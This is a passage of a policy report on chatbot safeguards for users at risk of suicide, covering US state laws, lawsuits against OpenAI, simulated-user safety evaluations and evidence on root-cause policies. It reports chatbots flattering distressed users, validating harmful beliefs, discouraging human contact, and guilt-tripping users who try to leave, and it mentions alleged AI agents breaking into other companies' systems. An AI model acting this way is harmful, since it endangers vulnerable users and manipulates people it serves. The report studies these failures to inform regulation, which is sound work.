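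Most of the 12 laws cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. The narrower laws might leave out general-purpose chatbots, which many people in distress turn to.

Oregon, Hawaii and Connecticut add less common requirements. Oregon requires companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how their chatbots should respond if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis contacts. Most of the laws do not cover this, although a single referral may easily fail. Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, and its law is the only one of the 12 with no exemption for business chatbots and other narrow uses.

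Connecticut goes furthest by forbidding companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that it is "capable of" certain harmful interactions, rather than requiring only reasonable precautions. These interactions include offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. A strict reading could exclude almost every chatbot for minors, since one that rarely produces such interactions is still capable of them.

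The clinical standards may be hard to apply. Hanson knows of no highly accurate, widely validated way to predict suicide or self-harm at scale outside clinical settings, and notes that none of the laws defines when a chatbot should end a conversation. Specialists also disagree about what the laws contain. Hanson finds a "clinical best practices" standard in Connecticut's law and "evidence-based" requirements in several states, while Tobey and colleagues find "clinical best practices" only in Oregon's law and "evidence-based" requirements only in Hawaii's.

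### California and New York go further

Two states soon passed stricter laws for minors. California's legislature passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

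The California State Senate press release lists the measure's main provisions. Companies must assess the risks of a companion chatbot before releasing or substantially changing it, and submit to independent audits. They must notify a child's parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or if they know the child has already self-harmed. By default, a child's account has time limits, no notifications and a limited memory of past conversations, and only a parent can change those settings. Families can sue over some violations, including failures to make crisis referrals or notify parents.

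New York followed on 28 October with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits particular kinds of behaviour, whereas California relies heavily on risk assessments and audits. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists 12 "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not present itself as human or as having human emotions, claim a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user, encourage secrecy, or promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm. The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation. A company may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but it needs other evidence that a user is an adult.

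The New York law covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, except those limited to purposes such as customer service. Its wording leaves room for dispute. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

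One provision of the New York law could weaken another safeguard, the detection of suicide risk. It bars features that use what a minor disclosed about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier, or in any previous session. This should make it harder for a chatbot to build a false intimacy. Read literally, though, it would also stop the chatbot from taking into account that a teenager had talked about suicide the day before. The same would apply to earlier disclosures of an attempt or of self-injury, which are among the most useful warning signs. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law, which could clarify whether the ban covers risk detection.

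### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Attorneys general are also using older consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits share counsel and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had brought a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims.

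The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Separate claims concern AI agents that broke into other companies' systems.

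A claim of deception may be easier to prove than a claim that a chatbot caused a death, because it concerns what OpenAI knew and what it told the public. Proving deception would not settle how much harm the chatbot caused. Four people or families also filed private suits in San Francisco on the same day, alleging harm from OpenAI's products. Causation is likely to matter more in those cases.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Fortune points out that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The states answered that it was far from clear the current version was any less dangerous.

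### Tests with simulated users

Safeguards can be judged separately on what the chatbot says, what the user does next and whether fewer people come to harm. Simulated conversations can measure only what the chatbot says, but they let researchers test how several products respond to the same crisis without endangering anyone.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison here. Most of the researchers work for a Singapore government agency. They created six fictional people in distress, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow, and had a language model play each one at two stages of crisis, one with passive suicidal thoughts and the other with an explicit plan. They kept 10 conversations for each character and stage on each of eight versions of six products, or 960 conversations of 20 turns. They used the products'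 public versions between May and July 2026, so the tests included safeguards that companies had added around the model.

Another AI model then checked every reply for nine kinds of red flag, such as validating a harmful belief, discouraging human contact or encouraging a harmful act. Liao and colleagues counted a conversation as high-intensity harm if it contained at least five red flags.

| Product | Conversations with at least five red flags | Average red flags per conversation |
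|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" character | 92.5% | 15.1 |
| Character.AI, "bully" character | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, "best friend" character | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

Some of the averages in the last column follow from other figures in the study, such as the separate averages for the two stages.

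The gap between products suggests that the worst companies could do much better. The general-purpose chatbots made crisis referrals in about 83% of cases, compared with about 5% for the companion apps. Yet even the two safest products had at least one red flag in nearly half of their conversations. Liao and colleagues attribute these flags to isolated misjudgements rather than sustained harm.

Chatbots sometimes recognised a crisis and still responded harmfully. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations met the threshold for high-intensity harm. Among the general-purpose chatbots, those that recognised risk better gave only slightly fewer harmful replies. This is a problem for laws that focus on detection and referral, because a chatbot could detect the danger, give a helpline number and still respond harmfully in the rest of the conversation.

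Products also responded differently as the crisis deepened. When the fictional user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, the share of conversations with high-intensity harm fell from 23% to 10% for GPT-5.5 and rose from 65% to 100% for Grok. Character.AI's three characters recognised the danger less often at the planning stage, when the danger was most urgent. Part of the change could come from the AI judge, which may react more strongly to explicit language.

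The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking. One reply could receive several red flags, so five flags do not necessarily mean five bad replies. Six experts checked the definitions of the red flags, but not how accurately the AI judge applied them. They agreed least about "substituting professional care", which only two thirds endorsed before the researchers revised the definitions. That flag also increased most on companion apps as the crisis deepened. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might have favoured OpenAI's product. The three Character.AI characters, one of them deliberately hostile, cannot represent the tens of millions that users have created.

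### Two tests of Replika with different results

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested companion apps on a wider range of problems. They created nine fictional users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, eating disorders or violent misogynistic beliefs, and a clinical psychologist helped choose the profiles. After some introductory conversation, each user went through scenarios designed to bring out risky replies. An AI model judged 15.2% of 1,674 replies from Replika and 35.7% of 1,586 replies from Character.AI to be harmful.

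These rates are often relevant to mental health but are not rates for conversations about suicide. The scenarios also covered sexual role-play, infidelity and requests for financial information. Replika did worst with eating disorders and substance use, where more than half of its replies in some scenarios were harmful. When a depressed user described withdrawing from other people, 47% of its replies were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

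Replika did much better when the depressed users talked about suicide. None of its replies was harmful in the scenario with active suicidal thoughts, and 6% were in the scenario with passive ones. That seems hard to reconcile with the results of Liao and colleagues, in which 77% of Replika's conversations about suicide contained at least five red flags. Several differences could explain it:

- Juneja and Lomidze gave each reply a single verdict, harmful or not, whereas Liao and colleagues counted nine kinds of failure and added them up over 20 turns.
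- Each suicide scenario in the earlier test produced only about 30 replies, so one or two different verdicts would noticeably change the rate.
- The fictional users in the Singapore study had explicit plans in half of the conversations, and Replika received three times as many red flags in those as in the others.
- The two teams used the app at different times, and its maker may have changed it in between.

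A regulator who wanted to cap the rate of harmful replies would first have to choose one of these definitions. The AI judge in the Juneja and Lomidze test also disagreed with the human reviewers on about 13% of the replies they checked, so its finding that 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful is a rough estimate.

Both studies found that companion apps tended to fail by agreeing with users and were seldom hostile. In the test by Juneja and Lomidze, 91% of Replika's replies supported or echoed what the user had said, and these made up most of the harmful replies. When a user stated a risky intention, about two thirds of all Replika's replies were harmful. Replies that redirected the conversation or set a boundary were rarely harmful, but they made up less than 5% of the total. A filter that blocks information about methods would miss much of this harm, because a warm reply can reinforce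 a dangerous idea without containing any forbidden information.

### Newer models are not always safer

A company can change a chatbot for everyone at once, but the change may make it less safe. Stamatis and colleagues put 10 published test prompts about suicide and self-harm to three successive OpenAI models, 100 times each. An AI judge rated 12% of GPT-5's responses harmful, 44% of GPT-5.1's, and 29% of GPT-5.2's. The figure for Ash was 0.4%.

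Most of the researchers work for a company that would gain commercially from showing that a specialised chatbot is safer than a general one. They also tested the OpenAI models through the API, so the results do not include protections that exist only in ChatGPT. However, they tested Ash without its separate classifier too, and bias towards Ash would not explain why GPT-5.1 did so much worse than GPT-5.

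The same team used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. All three OpenAI models always answered the lowest-risk questions directly. Two of them almost never answered the highest-risk questions directly, and the third did so 14% of the time. At the second-highest level, the share of direct answers ranged from 34% to 79%. Every model scored close to 100% on two other published test sets, so those tests are no longer useful for distinguishing good safeguards from mediocre ones. A company could truthfully advertise a near-perfect score on one test even if its model did badly on another.

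### Safeguards in live use

Tests with invented users may not represent what real people say, so Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. All the users had agreed to the use of their data. An AI judge flagged conversations with possible signs of suicide risk or self-injury, and psychologists reviewed those that Ash's own classifier had not flagged.

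The judge flagged 800 conversations. Ash's classifier had caught 456 of them, and the psychologists reviewed the remaining 344 or so and found real signs of risk in 80. In 77 of those 80, Ash's conversational model had offered crisis contacts by itself. The three failures all involved self-injury rather than suicide. Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three out of 800.

That rate is slightly too low, because the 800 conversations include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. Excluding these leaves at most 536 conversations with real risk and a rate of at least 0.56%, which is still low. Two layers are useful because the classifier alone missed at least 15% of the conversations with real risk (80 of 536), and the conversational model made up for nearly all of these misses.

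The true failure rate could be higher, because psychologists never saw conversations that the AI judge missed. In December, they reviewed only conversations that the judge had flagged in at least three of four attempts, compared with one of four in September. This stricter threshold makes the absence of failures in December less reassuring. People who choose a mental health chatbot may also state their distress more openly than users of a general one. The study checked only whether crisis contacts appeared, not whether Ash said anything harmful before or after. Ash's low failure rate therefore cannot be compared directly with the red flags in simulated conversations.

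A test of ChatGPT for Teens was much less encouraging. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched the teen version. Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play, but others failed, and some performed worse after the launch.

Parental alerts were among the failures. Testers posing as teenagers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Some of these conversations lasted an hour, according to Fowler (2026) in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Fowler belongs to the group that ran the tests.

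The group campaigns for stricter rules. Its results apply to new accounts, so the alerts may work better on accounts with a longer history, but a parent who has just linked an account would expect them to work immediately. Faulty alerts may be worse than none if they lead parents to watch less closely. California's new law requires parental notification, and these results suggest that independent audits will be needed to check whether it happens.

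### From better replies to less harm

None of these studies measured whether safeguards reduced suicide or self-harm. Those with fictional users could not, because there was no one to call a helpline or come to harm. The Ash study involved real people but did not track who contacted a crisis service or how they were doing a week later.

In one of Ash's three recorded failures, a user talked about wanting to self-harm, and Ash calmed the conversation without giving a helpline number. The user later commented that the urge had gone away. The study counted this as a failure even though, by the user's own account, the conversation had helped. It would also count a safeguard as successful if a chatbot displayed the right number to someone who ignored it.

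The new laws will produce more data, but much of it will have the same limitation. According to Hanson, most of the laws that require suicide protocols also make companies report the number of referrals. These counts would not show whether anyone received help, and a rising number could mean that more users are in distress, that the detector has become more sensitive or that it is raising more false alarms.

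Companies could measure more directly what users do after a referral. They could randomly assign different forms of referral, all acceptable to clinicians, and compare how many people opened a chat with a crisis service or later said they had spoken to someone. Partnership on AI lists evaluating the outcomes that matter as one of the problems companies have yet to solve. Measuring the effect on deaths would be far harder, because suicide is so uncommon that a trial would need an enormous number of participants.

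Because the state laws take effect at different times, researchers could also compare self-harm in states where a law has taken effect with self-harm in states where it has not, much as they compare bridges before and after a barrier is built. This would work only if companies changed their products in some states and not in others. Making the same changes nationwide would protect more people, but it would remove the difference between states that researchers need.

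## The case for acting on root causes

A bridge barrier protects people who reach the bridge in despair but does little to reduce how many people feel that way. Advocates of acting on root causes want to lower that number by changing people's living conditions or companies' incentives. Some studies of living conditions are large and careful, but most of the evidence is about money, while much of the worry about chatbots is about loneliness.

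### Two questions about illness

In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished two questions that doctors tend to treat as one: why a particular person falls ill, and why a population has as much of the illness as it does. The answers can differ completely. *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's commentary on Rose's argument, gives an example. If everyone in a country smoked the same number of cigarettes, smoking would explain none of the difference between people who got lung cancer and people who did not. Researchers would attribute the disease to personal susceptibility, and to discover the effect of smoking they would have to look at another country where people smoked less.

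The two questions also lead to different remedies. In another of Marmot's examples, children fall ill in villages without clean water. Someone who asks why one child is ill and another is not may advise families to boil their water, while someone who asks why one village has more illness than the next may build a clean water supply.

*Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American suicide rate has risen by 37% since 2000. Comparisons between individuals show that past attempts, self-injury and mental illness raise a person's risk of suicide, but these comparisons do not explain why the national rate has risen. People's inborn susceptibility can hardly have changed that much in a generation, so something about their circumstances probably has.

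Loneliness raises the same difficulty. If almost everyone in a society sees less of other people than their parents did, comparing its lonelier and less lonely members will miss the effect of the general change. Research on chatbots will have this problem too, once so many people use them that few comparable non-users remain.

Rose also pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. Women under 30 had the lowest risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but in the figures he used they had about half of the affected babies because they had 78% of all births.

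Suicide may follow a similar pattern. In a hypothetical population of one million, 20,000 people are severely isolated and die by suicide at a rate of 100 per 100,000 a year, while the rate among everyone else is 10 per 100,000. The isolated group would have 20 deaths a year and everyone else 98. Halving the rate in the isolated group would prevent 10 deaths, while lowering everyone else's rate by only 15% would prevent nearly 15. *A Markov chain model for studying suicide dynamics* supports this reasoning with a model in which a small reduction in risk across the large healthy population does more to reduce suicide than a reduction among people with mental illness. In practice, this is true only if lowering the risk of the healthy majority is at least as feasible, which cannot be determined from a model.

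A bridge barrier covers the whole population, as Rose recommended, but leaves the causes of despair in place, so it is hard to classify under his distinction. He regarded measures that only protect susceptible people as a stopgap, because each new generation would need them again.

### Cash transfers in Indonesia and Brazil

In 2007 Indonesia began paying cash to very poor households on condition that they used health and education services. The payments came to about a tenth of a household's usual spending and lasted for up to six years. The programme covered 13% of subdistricts at the start and 57% by 2013. *Income Shocks and Suicides* (Christian, Hensel and Roth, 2018) uses this staggered expansion to compare the change in suicide rates in subdistricts that had joined with the change over the same years in subdistricts that had not. This difference-in-differences method removes any fixed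 difference between places and any trend they share. The programme lowered the suicide rate by an estimated 0.36 per 100,000 people a year, or 18%. The fall appeared in the first year of payments and lasted for the six years of the programme.

Officials chose places partly because they were poor, so the two groups might have diverged even without the payments. Their suicide rates had followed similar trends before the payments began, which is reassuring. Christian and colleagues also checked their result against an experiment, because the government had chosen some of the first subdistricts at random. There the rate fell by a similar amount, 0.34 per 100,000, but the result was not statistically significant. With only about 310 subdistricts, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect more than twice that size. The experimental result is consistent with the main one but adds little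 support for it.

Rainfall provided another test of the link between income and suicide, since good rains raise farmers' incomes and nobody chooses where they fall. Suicide rates were lower after wetter growing seasons. Farmers also had fewer symptoms of depression, but people outside farming did not, so the weather was probably not improving everyone's mood directly. The cash payments prevented about three times as many suicides in a dry year as in a wet one (0.3 per 100,000 compared with 0.1), as one would expect if they worked by relieving hardship.

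The size of the Indonesian effect is harder to believe. Only about one household in ten received the money. If all the benefit went to those households, their suicide rate must have fallen by 89%, to below that of their better-off neighbours. Christian and colleagues think it more plausible that some of the benefit spread to other people, in which case the rate among recipients fell by about 59%. The data are also imperfect, because village heads reported the suicides and the census question changed between waves, so the 2014 figures include attempts as well as deaths. The result still held when the researchers used cruder measures that changed less over time.

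Brazil's Bolsa Família programme paid poor families if their children attended school and the women and children kept health appointments. *Relationship between the Bolsa Família national cash transfer programme and suicide incidence* (Machado, Williamson and colleagues, 2022) studied 76.5 million people aged 10 or over on the national register for social programmes. Between 2004 and 2015, 36,742 of them died by suicide. The suicide rate was 5.4 per 100,000 a year among recipients and 10.7 among non-recipients.

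Machado and colleagues then gave more weight to non-recipients who resembled recipients in age, sex, education, employment, housing and whether they lived alone. The resulting incidence rate ratio was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.45). It was 0.36 among women and 0.45 among people aged 10 to 24. These ratios compare two groups over the same period, unlike the ratios for bridges, which compare one place before and after a barrier.

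The payments probably did not cause the full 56% reduction. The confidence interval is narrow because the sample was enormous, but a large sample does not remove bias. The researchers had no data on earlier mental illness. They saw no strong reason why it should differ between the groups, but it could, because people who are becoming severely depressed may struggle to meet the programme's conditions. The researchers also stopped following recipients when their payments ended, so any later suicides in that group would not count against the programme. An earlier study, cited by Machado and colleagues, compared whole municipalities and found only 6% fewer suicides where more people received the payments. That figure includes many people who received nothing, so the true effect on recipients is probably between 6% and 56%.

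### Wages, benefits and health coverage in the United States

American states raise their minimum wages and tax credits for low-paid workers at different times, which allows the same kind of comparison as in Indonesia. *Can Labor Market Policies Reduce Deaths of Despair?* (Dow, Godøy and colleagues, 2020) examined deaths among adults aged 18 to 64 from 1999 to 2017. Among adults with no more than a high school education, a 10% increase in the minimum wage reduced suicides not involving drugs by 2.7%, and a 10% increase in the tax credit reduced them by 3.0%. Raising both by 10% would probably prevent more than 700 suicides a year.

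Several checks suggest that the policies caused the decline. Suicide trends were similar beforehand in states that adopted the policies and states that did not, and the drop came when the policies took effect. Dow and colleagues found no significant reduction in deaths among college graduates, few of whom earn the minimum wage, or in deaths from cancer, which a pay rise could hardly affect so quickly. The effects were no larger among non-White groups, which fits a causal explanation less well because people in those groups are more likely to benefit from the policies. Neither policy significantly reduced deaths from alcohol or drug overdoses, which are also called "deaths of despair".

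Purtle and colleagues reviewed research on a wider range of policies, including two that directly concern access to care. The first is the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which many states have extended to more adults. The second is parity laws, which require insurers to treat mental health care much like other care.

| Policy | Example of a favourable finding | Contrary results and gaps |
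|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage raised by $1 | Suicide rate 1.9% lower, 2006–2016 | Some studies found no effect |
| More generous unemployment benefits | Weaker link between unemployment and suicide, 1968–2008 | Few studies |
| Easier access to food assistance | Lower suicide rate | Only two studies |
| One more hour of required paid sick leave | Rate among men 0.1% lower | No significant effect among women |
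| Medicaid expansion | 1.2 fewer suicides per 100,000 people a year | At least one study found no effect |
| Mental health parity laws | Rate about 4% lower the following year | States have sometimes enforced the laws weakly |

Purtle and colleagues warn that suicide is so rare that many studies of this kind are too small to detect a real effect. But if researchers and journals favour striking results, the published estimates may be too high. The Medicaid findings are more convincing because one study also measured changes in treatment that could link coverage to suicide. After states expanded coverage, admissions to mental health facilities and prescriptions for common mental disorders rose, while suicides fell modestly.

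In 2024 *The Lancet Public Health* published six papers arguing that governments should stop treating suicide as a purely clinical problem. In the last paper, *Preventing suicide*, Hawton and Pirkis (2024) compare people already having suicidal thoughts to the tip of an iceberg. Treatment is essential for them, but a much larger group has troubles, such as debt, domestic abuse or heavy drinking, that may lead to suicidal thoughts later. Hawton and Pirkis want every government department to be accountable for its effect on suicide, including those responsible for finance, housing and employment. They recommend both addressing root causes and limiting access to means, which they count among the measures that work before a crisis begins.

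### Weak and mixed results

The evidence is least encouraging for young people in rich countries, who are also the heaviest users of chatbots for emotional support. *State Minimum Wage and Mental Health Among Children and Adolescents* (Kavanagh, McConnell and Slopen, 2024) used surveys of nearly 1.7 million young Americans to test whether a higher minimum wage improved 15 outcomes, including depression, anxiety, substance use and suicide attempts, and found no clear improvement in any of them. Children in poorer households showed little sign of benefit either.

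That result is compatible with no benefit to adolescents' suicidal behaviour, and also with a benefit similar to the one in adults. About 9% of the adolescents reported a suicide attempt in the past year. For each extra dollar on the minimum wage, that share fell by an estimated 0.17 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.47 to a rise of 0.13). A fall of 0.47 points from 9% would be a relative reduction of about 5%, at least as large as most of the estimated effects on adult suicide.

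Studies of milder distress also conflict. *Preventing depression in high-income countries*, a systematic review, includes an American study that linked each additional $1,000 of tax-credit income to a fall in distress of only 2–3% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Two other studies found no short-term effect. Two British studies used the same data to examine the minimum wage introduced in 1999, and only one found that it reduced distress.

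National financial programmes had better results in *The power of the social*, a review of social interventions around the world. Of 13 programmes, most of them cash transfers, ten improved mental health, two showed no benefit, and one in Tanzania was followed by fewer depressive symptoms among men but more among women. Jaffee, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Annual Research Review* that much of the evidence on cash transfers for young Americans comes from a fairly small set of studies. A payment that relieves severe poverty may do more than a slightly higher wage in a rich country, and the Indonesian results for dry years also suggest this.

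The gap in evidence is larger for loneliness. Hawton and Pirkis call it a major risk factor for suicide and suggest that stronger communities could reduce the risk, but they do not include it among their examples of successful interventions. No research comparable to that on cash transfers shows that a national policy against loneliness reduces suicide. Advocates can fairly argue from the evidence that money and health coverage help, but the claim that governments know how to reduce loneliness goes beyond that evidence.

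### Why people in distress turn to chatbots

Advocates of social policy see the popularity of chatbots among people who cannot find, afford or face therapy as a symptom of unmet need. People in distress also turned to earlier technologies. According to Purtle and colleagues, young people have told researchers that they use social media and discussion forums for support when distressed, even though some of those forums normalise suicide.

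Official figures on unmet need probably miss many of these people. In one of the surveys that Kavanagh and colleagues used, covering 2016 to 2022, parents and other caregivers reported that 1.2% of American children aged 3 to 17 had gone without needed mental health care in the past year. But caregivers can report only the needs they know about. In the other survey, which asked high school students directly between 2001 and 2021, 16.7% had considered suicide in the past year. The gap is wide, although the surveys cover different ages and years, and not every student who considers suicide lacks care. In RAND's survey of adolescents and young adults, most of those who sought emotional help from a chatbot had told nobody, so many of their parents would not have known of any unmet need to report.

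A shortage of care also limits what safeguards can achieve. A chatbot can recognise distress, respond well and recommend a therapist, but the recommendation is little use to someone who has no insurance or must wait months for an appointment. Better detection would send more people to services that may have no room for them. Spending on care and spending on safeguards therefore depend on each other, at least for users who need more than one conversation.

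The argument from unmet need has untested steps. Better incomes or care would have to reduce distress among people likely to use chatbots, and lower distress would have to reduce the harm linked to chatbots. More care might not even reduce chatbot use, since RAND found that young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician were more likely to seek a chatbot's advice. But more care might make that use safer, because someone else would know about the problem and could notice if the chatbot was making it worse. Researchers could study this by comparing states that expand mental health coverage at different times, but they would need data on chatbot use that companies mostly do not share.

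### Companies' incentives as a cause

Other advocates of acting on root causes think that this account places too little responsibility on the companies. A person may turn to a chatbot out of loneliness, but what happens next depends on how its developer designed it. The World Health Organization counts both helpful and harmful business activities among the commercial determinants of health, as Jankhotkaew, Kosinska and colleagues (2026) explain in *Commercial determinants of health*. A company's decision to offer free emotional support is therefore a commercial determinant, and so is a decision to make its chatbot hard to leave.

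A company's incentives can cause harm that nobody there intended. Suppose a company tests several versions of a companion chatbot and keeps whichever one brings users back most often. If a version that sounds hurt when people leave does best, the company will keep it, even if nobody decided to make users feel guilty. The pressure depends on how the company earns its money. Advertising brings in more when people stay longer. With a flat subscription, longer use brings in no extra money and adds to computing costs, but the company still gains if users feel unable to cancel.

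*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, reports manipulation in 37.4% of 1,200 farewell exchanges with companion apps. The tactics included making users feel guilty for leaving and hinting at something they would miss.

This is the most direct evidence that some companion apps pressure users to stay. A crisis safeguard would not catch it, because a user who says goodnight is showing no sign of danger. The percentage does not establish why the apps behave this way, how many users stayed because of the pressure, or how many became worse off. A language model may have learned clingy farewells from fiction and ordinary conversation, without any commercial pressure, but a company that knows about the pattern and leaves it in place is still making a commercial choice.

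Other industries show how such choices can persist. *Seeing the similarities* (van Schalkwyk, Knipe and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways of thinking about products linked to suicide. Governments treat bridges and paracetamol as hazards to make safer by design. With alcohol, gambling, opioids, firearms and pesticides, companies and policymakers often maintain that the product is safe if used properly, and blame "problem gamblers" or "opioid abusers" for the harm. People then have to protect themselves in surroundings that companies have made dangerous.

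Chatbot companies could shift attention in the same way if they answer each case by pointing to the user's earlier troubles. Those troubles can be real and important, as OpenAI argues about Adam Raine, and a court has to consider them. But vulnerable users are also foreseeable, because a company with hundreds of millions of users knows that some of them are suicidal, just as a bridge authority knows that some people on the bridge will be.

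Gambling offers the closest comparison to dependence on a chatbot. According to van Schalkwyk and colleagues, gambling companies earn much of their profit from heavy users, and Britain's regulator relies on the companies to watch for signs of harm that also identify their best customers. The researchers see no evidence that this monitoring prevents suicide. A companion app required to detect dependence would face a similar conflict if its most dependent users were also its most loyal subscribers. *'Playing to extinction'*, an analysis of gambling and suicide, extends responsibility to other organisations that share the revenue. For chatbots, these might include app stores that take a share of subscriptions.

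Lobbying can protect such incentives. Hawton and Pirkis describe how the alcohol and gambling industries block limits on supply that are known to work, and favour measures that rely on individuals to moderate their own behaviour. Break reminders and optional parental controls are similar, since they leave it to the user or a parent to act. In US states, technology companies have sought to exempt some of their key products from chatbot laws.

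It is less certain that restraining an industry reduces suicide. The best evidence concerns alcohol. One American study that Purtle and colleagues cite compared people just below and just above the legal drinking age of 21, who should otherwise be similar. It found that suicide deaths rose by 16% at 21. Another study linked a $1 increase in cigarette tax to 11% lower odds of suicide.

After a 1981 law let Alaska Native communities set their own alcohol rules, suicide rates fell by almost half in communities that banned or restricted sales but let people import alcohol for their own use. Hawton and Pirkis report no equivalent fall in communities that banned both sales and imports. If availability alone drove the result, the complete bans should have worked at least as well. *Addressing the commercial determinants of mental health*, a review of earlier reviews, found some evidence that making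 alcohol or pesticides less available may lower suicide rates, but described the overall evidence as very limited.

### Remedies that change incentives

If incentives are a cause, neither crisis safeguards nor welfare policy will be enough. A crisis referral can work as intended in an app that otherwise encourages dependence. Higher wages and more therapists would reduce the number of vulnerable users but would not stop a company from profiting from those who remain. Advocates of this view therefore favor design duties, legal liability and rules about business models.

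A design duty applies to ordinary conversations as well as emergencies. A law could forbid a chatbot to discourage users from leaving, and a regulator could test this by saying goodbye to it a thousand times. New York's new law for minors moves in this direction by banning flattery and claims of a personal relationship. Such a duty may need less proof than some other measures. Rose argued that removing an unnatural exposure is likely to be safe, whereas anyone who adds a new protective measure for the whole population should first show that it does no harm. Stopping a chatbot from making users feel guilty about leaving removes an exposure, while monitoring every message for signs of suicidal thoughts adds a measure with possible side effects.

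Liability leaves the design to the company but makes it pay for harm that a court finds it responsible for. This gives the company a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Liability works best for sudden, severe and well-documented harm. A person who has lost touch with friends over two years of nightly conversations may never think of suing, and would struggle to prove what caused the isolation. Liability is therefore likely to be weakest against gradual harm, which engagement incentives are most likely to produce.

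A government could regulate companies' business models by banning advertising based on what users reveal in distress, requiring cancellation to be as easy as signing up, or stopping companies from rewarding staff for the time minors spend with a chatbot. Such rules require less judgment about individual conversations, because an auditor can check a contract or a bonus scheme. But if companies lost advertising revenue, they might charge for chatbots that are now free, and the people with the least access to therapy would be the first to lose them.

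None of these remedies will last if the companies shape the rules. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues report that after the American opioid crisis, a Lancet commission called for curbs on drug promotion and an end to the industry's influence on universities, professional bodies, regulators and politics. For chatbots, the equivalent would include independent funding for public information about the risks and for safety research, since several of the researchers who test chatbots today work for companies that sell them.

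### Slow and diffuse?

Critics object that root causes, such as a poor labour market, take decades to change, which is too slow to help a teenager in crisis now. They also object that the benefits are spread too thinly to notice. Diffuse benefits attract little political support as well. Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for the way a measure can help a population a great deal while offering each person very little. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes the result as an "individualising pull", because programmes for people at obvious risk are easier to support than small changes for everyone.

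Policies on root causes can work quickly once governments adopt them, so the objection about speed is only half right. In Indonesia, suicides fell in the first year of payments, and in the American states they fell when the minimum wage rose. Adoption takes time, as it does for barriers. Campaigners for a net at the Golden Gate Bridge began in 2006 and saw it completed in 2024. Companies' incentives could change sooner than national poverty, because a single law can bind the few companies that dominate the market.

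Advocates can answer the charge of diffuseness by noting, as Purtle and colleagues do, that governments adopt most of these policies for other reasons and that the suicides they prevent are an unintended benefit. Supporters of a minimum wage do not have to justify it by its effect on suicide, let alone on harm linked to chatbots. But this also weakens the case for it as a response to chatbots in particular. Legislators who support higher wages would do so anyway, and a 2.7% fall in suicides is unlikely to persuade those who oppose them. Health coverage and duties on design are easier to defend as responses because they are more closely connected to the problem.

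Spreading responsibility across a whole government also risks each department leaving the work to another. To counter this, Hawton and Pirkis propose a national strategy signed by the head of government and monitored by a cross-departmental working group. They still recommend immediate clinical care for a teenager in crisis.

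## Does evidence from bridges and medicines apply to chatbots?

The strongest evidence for means restriction concerns bridges and pesticides. Because a conversation cannot kill someone the way these can, anyone who applies that evidence to chatbots has to identify what a chatbot supplies that a safeguard could withhold. This could be information about a method of suicide, encouragement during a crisis, or months of conversation that isolate a person or confirm a delusion. The comparison with a bridge is closest for information and weakest for the long conversations.

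### What a chatbot supplies

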